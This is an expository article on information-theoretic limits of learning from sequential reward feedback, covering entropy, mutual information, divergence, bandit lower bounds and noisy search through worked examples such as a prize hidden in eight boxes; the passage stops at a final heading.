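# Information-theoretic limits on learning from sequential reward feedback

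## What does it mean to measure learning from rewards in bits?

A learner that improves by trial and error acts, receives a score, or reward, for what it did, and acts again. Gamblers at slot machines learn this way, and so do programs that teach themselves arcade games. The rewards are evidence about something the learner needs to know but cannot observe directly. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that grew out of Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), measures this evidence in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The speed of learning depends partly on how many bits the hidden thing contains and how many each reward can provide.

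### A prize in one of eight boxes

Suppose someone puts a prize in one of eight boxes, chosen at random with equal probability, and leaves it there. The learner opens a box, hears only "right" or "wrong", and tries again.

The location of the prize is the hidden target, written θ. The learner's beliefs about θ before the first attempt form its prior distribution, here a probability of 1/8 on each box. Opening a box is an action. Anything the learner then sees, apart from the score, is an observation, and this game has none. The actions and observations of one attempt make up its trajectory, τ, which here is just the number of the opened box. The reward, R, is the score at the end, 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". An episode is one complete attempt, including its final reward, and the history consists of all trajectories and rewards so far. A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick its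 actions given the history. For example, opening the lowest-numbered box not yet tried is a better policy than opening a random box every time.

Most problems of interest have much richer trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on information in learning agents, gives the example of a dialogue in which someone wants to know how to replace a light bulb and the agent asks about the wattage. Each message the agent sends is an action, and each reply is an observation. The tutorial computes the reward from these actions and observations. If we instead keep the reward separate from the trajectory, as in the box game, we can work out which of the two carried the information.

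Reinforcement learning studies how a learner can find a policy that earns high reward in an environment it does not fully know. The learner finds out how well its action turned out, but not which action was correct. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], the expected sum of the rewards rₜ that policy π collects over time steps t, weighted by the discount factor γ. This factor is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The problem is hard because an action can have consequences that show up only much later, and because the learner's own behaviour determines what data it learns from.

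The bandit problem leaves out the delayed consequences. The learner chooses repeatedly among the same options, each with an unknown average reward, and no choice affects what the options will pay later. The eight boxes form a bandit problem in which chance plays no part in the rewards, since one box always pays and the others never do. Lu and colleagues instead use a set of possibly biased coins, where each action picks a coin and tosses it. A learner that wants heads has to divide its tosses between the coin that has done best so far and coins it knows little about. Lu and colleagues call the unpredictability of the toss itself aleatoric uncertainty, and the learner's ignorance of the bias epistemic uncertainty. Learning reduces only the epistemic kind. If the learner already knows that a coin is fair, it still can't predict the next toss, and seeing the result teaches it nothing more about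 the coin.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Shannon began with choices among equally likely possibilities. Following the engineer Ralph Hartley, he measured the information in such a choice by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. One advantage of this measure is that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one. When the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A choice among eight equally likely boxes therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

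For possibilities that are not equally likely, the measure is an average, the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The uniform prior over the boxes gives 3 bits again. If a hint instead puts half the probability on box 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven, the entropy drops to about 2.40 bits, although the boxes themselves haven't changed. Entropy depends on what the learner believes at the start, which is why the target needs a prior. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) treats the unknown in the same way and also gives entropy a concrete meaning. If the entropy is H bits, the best binary code that a receiver can decode as it arrives needs between H and H + 1 digits on average. For the eight boxes, a three-digit label is enough. Its digits answer three yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining boxes, starting with "is the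 prize in boxes 1 to 4?"

The learner may not ask halving questions, though. It can only open a box. A yes/no event with probability p has entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which peaks at 1 bit when p = 1/2 and shrinks towards 0 as the outcome becomes predictable. The first box is right with probability 1/8, so the answer has an entropy of h(1/8), about 0.544 bits. The prize's location and the choice of box together settle the answer completely. All of its unpredictability therefore comes from ignorance of the target, and the first guess reveals 0.544 bits on average.

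The same number comes out of a calculation that starts from the target:

| Answer to the first guess | Probability | Bits still missing | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 1/8 | 0 | 3 |
| "Wrong" | 7/8 | log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807 | 0.193 |
| Average | | 2.456 | 0.544 |

The 2.456 bits are the conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y), the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from seeing Y, which here is 3 − 2.456 = 0.544 bits. It is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) gives the same result, and it is never negative.

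Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. For rewards, it matters whether the action is known. Suppose the learner picks its first box by rolling an eight-sided die, and a bystander hears the answer without seeing which box was picked. The chance of hearing "wrong" is 7/8 wherever the prize is, so the bystander learns nothing about its location from the reward alone, and I(θ;R) = 0. For someone who also knows which box was picked, I(θ;R|τ) = 0.544 bits.

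One more quantity compares beliefs directly. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q. Let Q be the learner's prior and P its beliefs after the answer. "Right" moves all the probability onto one box, a divergence of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "wrong" spreads it over seven boxes, a divergence of log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0.544. The agreement is general: mutual information equals the expected divergence of the new beliefs from the old. The order of P and Q matters, however. With the two swapped, the divergence is infinite after either answer, because the new beliefs give zero probability to at least one box that the prior allowed.

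### Adding up over guesses

Information from several sources adds up by the chain rule:

I(X; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁) + … + I(X;Yₙ|Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term counts only the information that is new given everything before it. In the box game, the first guess is wrong with probability 7/8. Seven boxes then remain, and opening another reveals h(1/7), or about 0.592 bits. With probability 1/8, the first guess finds the prize and the learner has nothing more to learn. The second guess therefore adds 0.518 bits on average, and the two guesses together provide about 1.06 bits.

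The chain rule also splits a single episode in two:

I(θ; τ, R | history) = I(θ; τ | history) + I(θ; R | τ, history)

The first term on the right is the trajectory information and the second is the reward information. In the box game, the trajectory information is zero because the trajectory is just a number the learner chose using only the history and perhaps a die. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding point for posterior sampling, a method in which the learner draws a possible environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. The draw determines what the learner does next but adds no information about the target, which has to come from what happens during the episode. The total information over all episodes cannot exceed the target's initial entropy, which is 3 bits for the boxes, however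 long the game goes on.

### What an average hides

A learner receives either 3 bits or 0.193 bits from its first guess. The figure of 0.544 bits is an average over the prior, that is, over all the places where the prize might have been, and a single run can differ greatly from it.

A longer game shows how unevenly information can arrive. Banerjee (2021) works through "submarine" in *ORIE 4742*, a set of lecture slides for a Cornell course. One player hides a submarine in one square of an 8-by-8 grid, and the other shoots at one square per round. Specifying the location takes 6 bits. A miss on the first shot reveals 0.0227 bits, 32 misses reveal one bit in total, and 48 reveal two. In the slides' example, the 49th shot hits and reveals the remaining 4 bits at once. A hit on the first shot would have revealed all 6 bits, but the expected information from that shot is only about 0.116 bits.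 Limits on average information therefore allow a lucky run but rule out a policy that can reliably produce one.

A single answer can even make the learner less confident in the truth. The information from one particular pair of events is the pointwise mutual information, log₂ [p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it can be negative although its average cannot. Suppose the answers in the box game are false one time in ten, and the learner opens box 1, which contains the prize, but hears "wrong". The probability of hearing "wrong" was 0.8 averaged over all prize locations, but only 0.1 given that the prize is in box 1. The pointwise information is therefore log₂(0.1/0.8) = −3 bits, and the learner's probability for the true location falls from 1/8 to 1/64. The unreliable answer still helps on average, but it provides only 0.253 bits, less than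 half as much as an answer that is always correct.

The average is also calculated from the prior, so any mistake in the prior affects it. With the hint that favoured box 1, the learner expects to gain one bit by opening that box. If the hint was false, one bit is still the correct expected gain under the learner's prior, but it poorly predicts how the search will go.

### Bits received, bits retained and performance

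The bits counted so far are bits received, the information about the target that the history contains. A learner has to store that information before it can use it, and storage is limited. Lu and colleagues use the term "epistemic state" for the learner's running record of what it knows about its environment. For a program that learns arcade games from the screen, this might be the weights of a neural network plus a buffer of recent experience that drops its oldest entries as new ones come in. Bits retained are the information about the target that remains in this record. There can be fewer of them than bits received, but never more.

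Two wrong guesses at different boxes leave six of the eight as candidates, so they reveal log₂(8/6), or about 0.415 bits. A learner that records both guesses retains all of this information, while one that wipes its memory after every attempt may receive the same answers and retain none. The second learner's chance of success stays at 1/8 on each attempt, so it needs eight attempts on average to find the prize, compared with 4.5 for the first.

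That gap between 8 and 4.5 is a difference in performance, meaning the reward the learner earns, and there is no fixed rate for converting bits into performance. If each box is lined at random with red or blue cloth, a full description of the boxes takes 11 bits, 8 of which don't help find the prize. A learner that pursued information for its own sake could spend most of its effort on the cloth. Lu and colleagues cite experiments on the "noisy TV" problem, in which irrelevant but complicated patterns attracted a curiosity-driven agent and badly slowed its progress. They also repeat Howard's 1966 observation that if losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information. They recommend choosing a learning target that takes few bits to identify and still suffices for acting well. For complex environments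 there is little alternative, since the entropy of the whole environment is typically enormous or infinite.

In pure prediction, the link can be exact. Jeon and Van Roy consider a learner that assigns probabilities to each next outcome and receives a logarithmic penalty, which is larger the less likely it thought the actual outcome was. They prove that the best possible learner's average avoidable error over T predictions equals the information it has acquired about θ, divided by T. For a 3-bit target, that error is therefore at most 0.03 bits per prediction over 100 predictions.

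Learning from rewards has no such identity because, as Lu and colleagues put it, bits are means and not ends. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) adapted Shannon's measure to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. A reward learner has the opposite priority, so it may do well to stop investigating while much remains unknown if finding out more would lose more reward than it gained. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start.

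Performance can also improve when no new bits arrive. A learner that has listed seven of the eight boxes as wrong already has all 3 bits about the prize's location. If it keeps choosing among all eight at random, it still succeeds only one time in eight. If it works out which box is missing from the list, its next attempt is certain to succeed. By the data-processing inequality, no such computation can add information about the prize's location that the list did not already contain.

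## How fast can information about a target build up from rewards?

Computation cannot add bits of information about the target, so a learner that has too few must collect more feedback. How long that takes depends on how many bits the target contains and how many a single reward can reveal. The simplest case is a bandit problem, where the learner sees only its rewards.

### The most that one reward can reveal

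For a learner that knows the history and its own latest action, the information in the next reward is

I(θ; R | τ, history) = H(R | τ, history) − H(R | θ, τ, history).

The first entropy on the right is the learner's uncertainty about the reward before it arrives. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner also knew the target. This remaining uncertainty is noise. If the reward has finitely many possible values, the noise term cannot be negative, so the reward provides at most its own entropy in information about the target.

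A yes/no reward therefore reveals at most 1 bit, and it reveals the full bit only when the learner considered both answers equally likely. A reward with k levels reveals at most log₂ k bits, which is 2.32 for a five-star rating and 6.66 for a whole-number mark from 0 to 100. Real rewards usually reveal less. If nine ratings in ten are four stars and the rest are spread evenly over the other levels, the entropy is 0.67 bits. Extra levels add information when the learner can't predict which one will come up. In the game with eight boxes, opening box 4 and hearing "right" or "wrong" reveals 0.54 bits. If the possible answers are "right", "too low" and "too high", the same action reveals 1.41 bits.

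Now suppose a yes/no reward is flipped one time in ten. Even someone who knew the target would still have h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the reward the learner receives. Each reward can therefore carry at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the target. In communication engineering, this is a binary symmetric channel, and 0.531 bits is its capacity, the most information that one use of the channel can carry. Errors in 10% of the rewards remove almost half the information because the learner does not know which rewards are wrong. At 25% errors the capacity drops to 0.19 bits, and at 50% to zero.

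Many rewards are real numbers, such as a profit or a running time. Suppose a reward is the sum of a part that depends on the target, with variance S, and independent Gaussian noise with variance N. Shannon's 1948 paper shows that one such reward can reveal at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about the target. This limit is half a bit when S equals N and 3.33 bits when S is a hundred times N. Beyond that, each further bit requires S/N to be about four times as large. Bandit problems often have average rewards between 0 and 1, so S is at most 1/4. If the noise has standard deviation 1, one reward then reveals at most about 0.16 bits.

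As the noise approaches zero, this limit grows without bound, so there is no fixed limit on how much information a noiseless real-valued reward can carry. If the reward is the target's number on a list, a single reward identifies the target, however long the list is. Only the target's entropy then limits what the learner can find out. On a computer, however, a reward stored in 32 binary digits has at most 2³² possible values, so it carries at most 32 bits.

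### Adding up the rounds

Let Aₜ and Rₜ be the action and reward in round t of a bandit problem, and let "past" stand for all earlier actions and rewards. By the chain rule, the information in the whole history is the sum over rounds of I(θ; Aₜ, Rₜ | past). As in the box game, the learner chooses Aₜ from the past alone, so the action adds nothing and only the reward information remains. This gives the accumulation formula for bandits:

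I(θ; history) = Σₜ I(θ; Rₜ | past, Aₜ)

The argument depends on who chooses the actions. If an expert who knows the prize's location opens the boxes while the learner watches, the choice of box is itself evidence.

The sum cannot exceed H(θ). If no single reward reveals more than C bits, the sum also cannot exceed C times the number of rounds, so a learner that needs B bits must play at least B/C rounds on average. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach with the best action as the target. If 16 actions are equally likely to be best, the history can then never hold more than 4 bits about which one is best, even if it holds far more about how much reward each one gives.

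The learner's action adds no information about the target by itself, but it determines how much the reward can add, which can be far more for a good action than a bad one.

### One target among 1,024

Take 1,024 equally likely candidates, a target of 10 bits, and suppose that each action asks "Is it this one?" about a single candidate. The first answer is almost certainly "no" and reveals h(1/1,024), or about 0.011 bits. The questions get better as the list shrinks:

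| Candidates left | Bits revealed by the next answer, on average |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.011 |
| 512 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 0.116 |
| 8 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 1 |

A learner that never repeats a candidate finds the target after about 512 tries on average, compared with 1,024 for one that forgets its failures. Learning from any pass/fail reward is similarly slow when success is unlikely, as when a language model is graded on its attempts at a hard problem.

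Dividing 10 bits by the 0.011 bits from the first answer gives an estimate of about 895 tries, which is wrong for the learner with a memory because its later answers provide more information. In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) found a related shortcut in an earlier proof about searching with unreliable answers. The proof divided the total information by the expected gain per question, which they say takes careful probabilistic work to justify. Dividing by the largest possible gain per question is valid, but it gives only a minimum number of questions.

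Now suppose the action is a number x and the answer is whether the target is at least x. For example, a seller who can charge any of 1,024 prices learns from each offer whether the buyer's limit is at least that high. If the seller always tries the middle of the remaining range, both answers are equally likely, so each gives one bit, and ten offers are enough to find the limit. No strategy using yes/no answers can do better on average, because finding the limit takes ten bits and each answer gives at most one.

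The speed comes from splitting the remaining possibilities evenly, which doesn't always require choosing each question based on the last answer. In a game from David MacKay's textbook, used in course slides from the University of Liège, the learner identifies a number from 0 to 63 by asking for its six binary digits. Each digit gives one bit, and the learner could write down all six questions beforehand. With "above x?" questions, the learner must adapt because the middle of the remaining range depends on earlier answers.

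### When some answers are wrong

If each answer to "Is it above x?" has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, ten questions are no longer reliably enough. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats the target's position as a message and each question as one use of a binary symmetric channel. At this error rate, the channel carries at most 0.531 bits per use, so to be almost certain of the target, the learner needs at least 10/0.531, or about 19, answers on average.

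Adapting the questions to earlier answers does not raise the limit of 0.531 bits per answer. It corresponds to feedback in communication, where the sender sees what has reached the receiver and adjusts the next symbol. Shannon showed in 1956 that feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, one in which each use has independent noise. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (2025) calls this result counter-intuitive. Feedback can still make good codes simpler and errors rarer.

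A learner that tolerates some mistakes can get by with slightly fewer answers. Yavas (2026), in *A Tight Second-Order Converse Bound for Variable-Length Feedback Codes*, restates a bound that Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú proved in 2011. Rearranged for M equally likely candidates, capacity C and error probability ε, it gives the minimum expected number of answers N:

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ M − h(ε)] / C

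At a 5% error rate, the minimum for 1,024 candidates is about 17.4 questions on average. The factor 1 − ε arises because a learner that may be wrong 5% of the time can name any candidate without searching in nearly 5% of its runs, and search properly in the rest. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, describe an algorithm that does this and call it SillyBayesianScreeningSearch. Yavas proves that, for long messages, almost all the errors of the most efficient codes must similarly come from runs that stop early. Stopping early lowers the average number of questions but doesn't help in the runs where the learner searches properly. Gretta and Price prove that, for large problems, a search with error probability δ must use almost the full (log₂ M)/C questions with a probability close to 1 − δ.

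A simple way to cope with wrong answers is to repeat each of the ten halving questions and take a majority vote. Asking each question five times leaves about an 8% chance of ending at the wrong target. Asking each one seven times lowers that chance to below 3% but requires 70 answers.

A more efficient learner keeps a probability for every candidate and always asks about the median, the point with half the probability on each side. Suppose the first question is "Is it above 512?" and the answer is "yes". The learner multiplies the probability of every candidate above 512 by 1.8 and of every other candidate by 0.2, so the upper half now holds 90% of the total and the new median is near 740. A learner that trusted the first answer completely would have asked about 768 instead, and could not have recovered if the answer was wrong. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015)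 traces the median rule to Horstein, who devised it for sending a number over a noisy channel, and cites a proof by Jedynak and colleagues that the rule minimises the entropy of the final beliefs.

Gretta and Price quote a 1974 guarantee by Burnashev and Zigangirov. For 1,024 candidates, 10% wrong answers and a 5% chance of error, it puts the expected number of answers at no more than about 33, compared with the minimum of 17.4. Much of the gap comes from the extra answers needed to check the favourite candidate, and their number hardly grows with the length of the list. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, the guarantee is about 202 answers and the minimum is about 178.

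*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves essentially the same minimum for a target at a uniformly random position, so the limit doesn't depend on an opponent choosing where to hide the target. If some positions are likelier than others, the entropy of the prior, H(θ), replaces log₂ M. Dereniowski and colleagues prove this for searches on a network, where the learner names a node and is told which neighbour is closer to the target. They guarantee that the expected number of questions is at most [H(θ) + log₂(1/δ) + 1]/C. Their proof had to handle the fact that the probability often can't be split evenly, for example once a single node holds 60% of it.

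When a sensor can take only a few readings, the choice of measurements can greatly affect how much information they provide. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin, 2026) simulates a radar that has four readings to find a target in one of 16 cells arranged in a ring. Each reading reports "detected" or "not detected". It misses a target inside the beam 10% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the target is outside the beam. Each reading can provide at most about 0.62 bits, so four can provide at most about 2.48 bits. With a beam one cell wide, the best possible policy gained 0.89 bits. With a beam nine cells wide, it gained 2.46 bits, close to the maximum, by splitting the remaining probability roughly in half with each reading. A schedule fixed in advance gained 2.02 bits with the same wide beam. The adaptive policy was confident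 and correct in 85% of cases, compared with 74% for the fixed schedule.

In practice, errors also tend to become more common near the answer. Gretta and Price give the example of finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. A dose far too high gives a clear result, while the result of one close to the threshold is almost random. In their model, the learner has a row of coins sorted by their chance of heads and looks for where that chance crosses 50%, accepting any answer within a set margin. If every coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, each toss carries at most 0.029 bits. Finding the crossing point among 1,024 coins then takes roughly 340 tosses, compared with ten if each coin always landed the same way.

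### Why information adds up

These calculations add the bits from different answers. This works for independent events because their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms of those probabilities add, as Quanta Magazine (2022) explains in an article about the word game Wordle.

The totals also agree when the answers are not independent. In a four-cell version of the submarine game in *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025), a hit on the first shot reveals 2 bits. If the first shot misses and the second hits, the miss reveals 0.415 bits and the hit reveals 1.585 bits, which also add up to 2 bits.

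Other ways of measuring a change in belief lack this consistency. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares four intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses that a designer gives a learner for exploring, regardless of the task's own reward. Each bonus depends on how far the latest observation moved the learner's beliefs from an old distribution q to a new one p. The information bonus is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q. The Brier bonus is the sum of (p − q)² over all possibilities, the Hellinger bonus is the sum of (√p − √q)², and the absolute bonus is the sum of |p − q|.

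The learner faces a target of four independent fair bits, with 16 equally likely values, and makes one irrevocable choice. It can see all four bits at once, or it can see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the schemes pay as follows:

| Bonus | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
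| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the Hellinger and absolute bonuses, the best strategy is to learn less. With the absolute bonus, for example, seeing one fair bit removes half of the remaining possibilities and doubles the probability of the others, a total change of 1 however many possibilities there were. Three stages therefore give a bonus of 3. The full reveal raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers fifteen others from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.88. If a fourth stage revealed the last bit, the staged version would give 4 for the same final knowledge as the full reveal. Viteri and colleagues show that the staged version remains preferable when the discount factor is 0.9 or more.

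Mutual information avoids this because the expected bonus at each step equals the expected drop in entropy. When these drops are added, the intermediate entropies cancel, so the total depends only on the starting entropy and the average final entropy. The intermediate terms also cancel for the Brier bonus, which uses a different measure of uncertainty. But the Brier bonus is 1/16 for the first bit, 1/8 for the second and 1/4 for the third, although each bit is the result of one fair coin toss and has a mutual information bonus of 1.

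However, two strategies can gain the same total information at different speeds. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, an alarm either never rings, with probability 1/2, or rings once after an unknown delay. The prior makes each longer delay half as likely as the one before, which gives the target an entropy of 2 bits. A learner can ask at the start whether the alarm will ever ring, or it can only listen. After the first moment at which the alarm could ring, a learner that asked has gained 1.5 bits on average, compared with 0.81 for one that only listened. Both strategies approach 2 bits over unlimited time, so a learner that maximised the total would have no reason to ask, even though asking would put it ahead at every finite time.

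### Telling a good option from a slightly better one

Mutual information averages over a prior. Many results about bandits instead ask how much evidence it takes to tell one specific situation from another, and for that researchers use the divergence. Suppose there are two possible environments. In the first, option a (an "arm", after the levers of slot machines) has reward distribution νₐ, and in the second it has ν′ₐ. The same policy plays in both and produces histories with distributions P and P′. Then

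D(P‖P′) = Σₐ E[Nₐ] · D(νₐ‖ν′ₐ),

where E[Nₐ] is the expected number of times the learner pulls arm a in the first environment. This is the divergence decomposition. *Differential Privacy for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) derives it from the chain rule and lists earlier proofs that use it, going back to Auer and colleagues in 2002. *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) takes it from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on bandits.

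The proof starts from the probability of a history, which is a product over rounds. Each round contributes the probability that the policy picks its action given the past, and the probability that the chosen arm gives its reward. In the ratio of P to P′, the policy's factors cancel because the learner follows the same rule in both environments, leaving only the reward factors. Each pull of arm a therefore adds D(νₐ‖ν′ₐ) to the expected logarithm of the ratio. As in the accumulation formula, the learner's choices affect the evidence only by determining which arms are sampled.

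Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, turned this into a minimum number of pulls. If an event, such as the learner announcing that arm 1 is best, has probability x in one environment and y in the other, the sum on the right must be at least

d(x, y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

The step from whole histories to a single event applies the data-processing inequality, and bandit researchers still rely on it. For instance, *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) uses the lemma to put a lower bound on the probability that a learner suffers large losses.

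Take an arm that pays 1 either 50% or 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. The learner has to say which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. If the true rate is 50%, each pull contributes

D = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.029 bits.

The learner must announce "50%" with probability at least 0.95 when the true rate is 50% and at most 0.05 when it is 60%. Since d(0.95, 0.05) is 3.82 bits, the learner needs about 130 pulls on average if the true rate is 50%, and almost the same number if it is 60%.

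Answering this yes/no question takes 3.82 bits of divergence, even though the question's entropy is at most 1 bit. Divergence measures how strongly the evidence favors one possibility over the other, and it can grow without limit. Mutual information measures how much uncertainty the evidence removes, so it cannot exceed the entropy. If both rates are equally likely at first, the first pull provides only 0.0073 bits of mutual information, a quarter of the divergence. Fano's inequality, which links remaining uncertainty to the chance of error, implies that a 5% error rate requires at least 0.71 bits of mutual information. Dividing 0.71 by 0.0073 gives a minimum of about 98 pulls, which is correct but weaker than the minimum of 130.

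The 130 pulls are an average for a learner that stops as soon as it has enough evidence. A sequential test that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s comes close to this average. A learner that fixes the number of pulls in advance needs about 265 for the same reliability. Kaufmann and colleagues note that for Gaussian rewards with known means, the ratio between the two numbers approaches four as the permitted error shrinks.

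A learner needs more pulls when it knows less about the alternatives. Suppose it must find the better of two arms, one that gives a reward 50% of the time and another that does so 60% of the time. If it knows the two rates but not which arm has which, it again needs at least about 130 pulls in total. If it doesn't know the rates, its strategy must also work in environments where the order is reversed and both rates are close to 55%. Such an environment differs from the true one by only about 0.0073 bits per pull, so the minimum rises to roughly 520.

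The size of the gap matters even more, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the gap when the gap is small. Distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 13,000 pulls at the same error rate.

Each additional arm adds to the number of pulls needed. Suppose nine arms pay 50% of the time and a tenth pays 60%, and the learner knows none of this in advance. For each of the nine, Kaufmann and colleagues consider an environment where only that arm is different, paying slightly more than 60%. Only pulls of that arm can rule this out, so each of the nine needs at least about 130 pulls. The tenth needs a similar number to rule out the possibility that it pays less than the others. These minimums add up to about 1,300 pulls for a target of only 3.3 bits, if each arm was equally likely to be best. The learner may well need more, since the same calculation for two arms gives only about 260 pulls,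 half the minimum of 520.

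## What does a trajectory reveal that the reward does not?

In a bandit problem, all information about the target comes from the rewards, because the learner sees nothing else. Most learners also see other things, such as a robot's camera images or a chess opponent's replies, so both terms of the chain-rule split can be above zero. The trajectory information, I(θ; τ | history), is what the learner could find out about the target from an episode's actions and observations without that episode's reward. The reward information, I(θ; R | τ, history), is what the reward adds once the learner has the trajectory. Information found in both the trajectory and the reward counts only as trajectory information.

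### A score without its action

When the learner in the eight-box game picks its first box uniformly at random, the box number and the score each give 0 bits about the prize's location on their own but 0.544 bits together, an effect information theorists call synergy.

The chain rule also works in the opposite order, as I(θ; R) + I(θ; τ | R). The reward then contributes 0 bits and the box number contributes 0.544. The 0.544 bits therefore come from the reward and the box number together, and the usual order assigns them to the reward only because the reward comes last.

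The synergy is complete only because the die is fair. If a bystander knows that the learner always starts with box 1, the score alone gives the full 0.544 bits. If the die lands on 1 half the time and the other numbers are equally likely, the score alone gives about 0.094 bits. To learn from a reward, an observer needs to know which action produced it, or at least have a good guess.

Sometimes a learner also needs an observation to interpret the reward. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round whether the game reverses its answer, and a lamp shows the result of the toss. The lamp alone reveals nothing about the prize, but it lets the learner undo the reversals and recover all the information in the answers, which would otherwise be useless. A learner that ignores every observation that is uninformative about the prize on its own would ignore the lamp.

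### Where the bits arrive

**When the trajectory contains only the learner's own output**, as in the original box game, the trajectory information is zero, however long and elaborate the actions are. The learner learns only from the reward. A language model that writes an answer without tools and then gets a single score is in this position. Anything it knew before writing is part of its prior.

The condition on the history matters because an onlooker who hasn't seen the earlier rounds can learn a lot from watching an experienced player keep returning to the same box. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner does this by watching an expert and inferring the reward function behind the expert's choices, without seeing any rewards. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an expert who picks each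 action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return still achievable after that action and β measures how reliably the expert picks well. At β = 0, the expert acts at random and reveals nothing. With eight boxes, a payoff of 1 for the right one and β = 3, the expert opens the right box about 74% of the time. Watching one such choice gives 1.45 bits, well over twice what a learner gets from making its own first guess and seeing the score.

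A trajectory can be unpredictable without being informative about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues describe a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random, and the choices have high entropy but carry no information about the unknown rewards. An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, so in this grid it can keep selecting the jail forever without gaining any information about the rewards.

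**Observations depend on the target.** Now suppose that opening any box also shows which half of the row holds the prize. This gives 1 bit of trajectory information. The score adds information only if the opened box is in that half, which happens with probability 1/2. In that case its entropy is h(1/4), or 0.811 bits, so the reward information averages 0.406 bits and one try reveals about 1.41 bits in total.

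The hint gives 1 bit and the score in the original game gives 0.544 bits, but together they give less than 1.544 bits because their information partly overlaps. If the hint points to the half without the learner's box, the learner knows that its box was wrong without seeing the score. On the second try, the hint repeats, so the trajectory information drops to zero. The score now gives 0.75 bits on average because the learner searches only in the correct half.

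The total of 1.41 bits is the same as for opening box 4 when the possible answers are "right", "too low" and "too high", because in both games the outcome divides the eight boxes into groups of one, three and four. All the information counts as reward information in the game with three answers, but most of it counts as trajectory information in the game with the hint. The designer's choice of what to call the reward changes this division but not the total.

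Outside advice also counts as an observation. Shufaro and colleagues measure the information it provides in bits, as they do for the learner's own experience. Advice that narrows 16 equally likely arms to two provides 3 bits, leaving 1 bit to learn from the rewards. Written comments on a language model's answer are observations too.

**The reward is a known function of what the learner observed.** Suppose the lid swings open and the learner can see whether the prize is inside. The score then adds nothing, because the learner could have worked it out. A chess program that sees the final position and knows the rules doesn't need anyone to announce the winner. The three games compare as follows, in bits for the first try:

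| What the learner gets | Trajectory information | Reward information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number and score | 0 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| The same, plus the correct half | 1 | 0.406 | 1.406 |
| The same, plus a look inside | 1.406 | 0 | 1.406 |

In the last game, a learner that keeps only its box numbers and scores retains 0.544 bits and loses the other 0.862. If it picks the box with a fair die and keeps only the score, it retains zero bits.

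The learner has to know the function, though. Even when the situation fully determines the reward, the reward can give new information to a learner that has never been in that situation. In that case, the first visit provides reward information and later visits provide none.

### Learning with no reward at all

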